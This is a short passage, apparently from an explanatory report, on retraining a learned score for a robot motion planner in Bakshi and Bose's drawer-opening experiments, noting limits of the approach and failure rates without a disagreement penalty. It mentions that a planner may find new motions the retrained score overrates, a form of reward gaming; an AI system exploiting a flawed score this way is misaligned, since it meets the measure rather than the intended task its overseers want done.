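This approach still requires someone to judge the planner's behaviour, and a planner using the retrained score may find new motions that the score overrates. Bakshi and Bose report the approach only for the drawer, with a single round of new labels. Without the penalty for disagreement, hard search still failed to open the drawer in two of ten runs.
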